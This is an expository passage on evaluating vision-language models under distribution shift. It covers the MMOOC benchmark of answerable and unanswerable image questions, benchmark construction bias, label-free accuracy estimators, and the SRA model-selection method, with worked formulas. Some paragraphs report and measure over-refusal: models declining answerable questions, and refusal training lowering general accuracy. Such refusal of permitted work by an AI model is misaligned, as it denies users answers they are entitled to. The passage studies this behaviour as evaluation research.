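- The answer depends on something hidden, outside the frame or physically uncertain.
- The image lacks the evidence for a logical or mathematical conclusion.
- The answer requires background information, such as a person's identity.

The table shows mean scores for open-ended questions, with equal weight for each type of shift. For answerable questions, the score is the average of accuracy and a rating of the answer's reasoning by other language models. For unanswerable questions, it is the average of the refusal rate and a rating of the stated reason.

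| Model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 83.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.3 | 50.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 73.3 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 46.9 |
| o1 | 70.8 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.9 | 27.1 |

Most of these models were better at answering answerable questions than at declining unanswerable ones. Oddly, the two models in the lowest rows did badly at both. Excessive caution would not explain this, because it would lower the score on answerable questions but raise it on unanswerable ones. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 81.2 on answerable yes-or-no questions, so the way the researchers collected or graded its longer answers may have contributed to its low score.

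The way the benchmark was built may have favoured some models. Qwen3.5-122B, GPT-4o and o1 helped to write the questions, and Zhu and colleagues kept only those on which GPT-4o, o1 and o3 agreed about whether an answer was possible. All four models then took the test. ImageNet-A was filtered in the opposite way, by removing every image that the selecting classifiers got right. People checked the remaining questions, but this check could not restore those on which the three models had disagreed.

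Teaching models to decline unsupported questions can make them worse at answering others. Zhu and colleagues trained three small models on examples of good answers and refusals. The ratings of the models' reasons for refusing rose by 6.5 to 13.5 points, but their scores on MMStar, a general test of visual questions, fell by 3.7 to 5.2 points. Prompting Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse unsupported questions also made it worse at answerable ones. Prompting it to reason step by step gave a better balance between refusing and answering.

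MMOOC mainly varies whether the question fits the image, not how the objects look. A cartoon dog or a dog with five legs looks unusual, but questions about it can still be answered, so a model that declines doesn't help the user. Testing how models handle such objects would require asking the same answerable question about an ordinary and an unusual version of each object, and recording whether the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined.

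### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator who installs a model in a new warehouse has plenty of images but usually no correct answers for them. Researchers have proposed several methods for estimating accuracy from the model's outputs alone.

**Thresholded confidence** estimates a model's accuracy in a new setting, such as a warehouse, using labelled images from a familiar one. If the model is right on 90% of the familiar images, the operator finds the confidence level that 90% of its answers exceed. If only 80% of its answers exceed that level in the warehouse, the estimated accuracy there is 80%. The method assumes that confidence has the same relation to correctness in both settings. Pasted text broke this assumption in tests by Mohammad and Younis. In such a case, the operator could choose a model whose error rate was more than 40 percentage points higher than the best model's.

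**Agreement between models.** If two models answer the same yes-or-no questions, the operator can count how often they agree. Suppose both have the same accuracy a and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

g = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for the accuracy, and assuming that it is above 50%, gives

a = (1 + √(2g − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 82% then implies an accuracy of 90%. But if both models are right on only 70% of the images and make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree, and the formula gives an accuracy of 100%. Real models share many errors on unusual images, as ImageNet-A showed, so the estimate is likely to be too high where the operator most needs a warning. More elaborate versions also use agreement on familiar, labelled data, but they still work only if the relation between agreement and accuracy holds at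 the new site.

**Consistency under distortion.** Koddenbrock and colleagues use the label flip probability, which is the share of distorted copies of an image that receive a different label from the original. For K copies,

flip probability = (number of copies with a changed label) / K

If the model's label changes on 3 of 20 distorted copies, the flip probability is 15%. The method assumes that the distortions leave the correct answer unchanged. It also can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. For example, a model that calls a triangular gyoza a samosa in all 20 copies has a flip probability of zero.

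### Ranking models by the cues they follow

Shift-Reliance Alignment (SRA), the method that Mohammad and Younis propose, tries to predict which of several VLMs will make the fewest errors at a new site without running any of them there. It looks for cues that can suggest a wrong answer. A desk with a keyboard and a monitor, for example, suggests a computer mouse even when there isn't one. With a single cue, a model's score is

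SRA score = source error + reliance × shift

Source error is the model's error rate on 200 labeled questions about familiar images. Reliance is the extra error that the cue causes. To measure reliance on scene context, Mohammad and Younis erased an object, such as a mouse, from each of 100 images and asked the model whether it was there. They then asked about an unrelated absent object, such as a giraffe, and subtracted that error rate from the first. Both questions used the same edited image, so traces of the edit should largely cancel out. Shift is the share of questions at the new site for which the cue is misleading. With several cues, the method adds the product of reliance and shift for each one.

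Suppose model A has a source error of 6% and a reliance of 0.30, while model B has 10% and 0.10. At a shift of 5%, meaning the cue misleads on 5% of questions, A's score is 7.5% and B's is 10.5%. At a shift of 80%, A's score is 30% and B's is 18%. The scores are equal at a shift of 20%. The shift corresponds to the share of unusual images in the calculation of overall accuracy, and reliance corresponds to the accuracy gap.

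A separate program estimates the shift by flagging questions on which the cue seems to mislead. It makes mistakes, so the researchers correct the flagged share q using the rate at which it detects real cases (s) and the rate of false alarms (f):

shift = (q − f) / (s − f)

If the program flags 50% of questions, detects 80% of real cases and raises false alarms on 10% of the rest, the estimated shift is 0.40/0.70, or 57%. Measuring the detection and false-alarm rates took 650 to 1,200 labeled items from the target collection, so SRA still needs labels, but the operator does not have to run every candidate model at the site.

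The researchers fixed their predictions in advance, then tested them with 21 candidate models on new photographs from three collections. The cue was misleading on about 80% of the questions. The table shows the error rate of the model that each method chose.

| Collection | Lowest source error | Highest average confidence | SRA | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 6.6% | 5.3% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
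| OpenImages | 31.5% | 26.9% | 19.9% | 18.8% |
| Objects365 | 29.3% | 24.6% | 17.6% | 17.1% |

SRA came close to the best choice on OpenImages and Objects365 but, contrary to the prediction, brought no clear improvement on COCO. In an earlier comparison on similar images from OpenImages and Objects365, none of the nine methods that run the models on the target images, including agreement, came within 5 points of the best candidate. Across a wider range of 87 test sets, SRA and source error selected different models in 29 cases, and SRA's choice made fewer errors in 27 of them.

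Always choosing the model that least often reported absent objects on an existing hallucination test worked as well as SRA on the earlier OpenImages and Objects365 sets. It did worse over the wider range of test sets, where its choice averaged 4.4 points above the best error rate, compared with 2.2 for SRA. An operator could also collect labels from the site and choose the model that is most accurate on them. With 650 labels, this would come within 0.4 points of SRA on OpenImages and Objects365, and on COCO, 100 labels were enough to beat SRA. However, SRA can use one calibration sample for several mixes of questions from the same collection.

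The method assumes that a model has one error rate for all misleading questions and another for all other questions, that the effects of different cues add up, and that the flagging program works equally well on the calibration sample and the new images. The score is much better at ranking models than at predicting their error rates. On COCO, the predicted rates were several times too high. An operator can therefore use the score to choose a model, but not to decide whether that model is accurate enough to use.

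Mohammad and Younis tested only questions about whether an object is present. Extending SRA to unusual shapes would require edits that change only an object's shape, and a program that counts oddly shaped objects at the new site. That program might overlook the same objects as the VLMs. Counting its misses would take a labeled sample of the site's images, which the operator could also use to measure the VLMs' accuracy directly.
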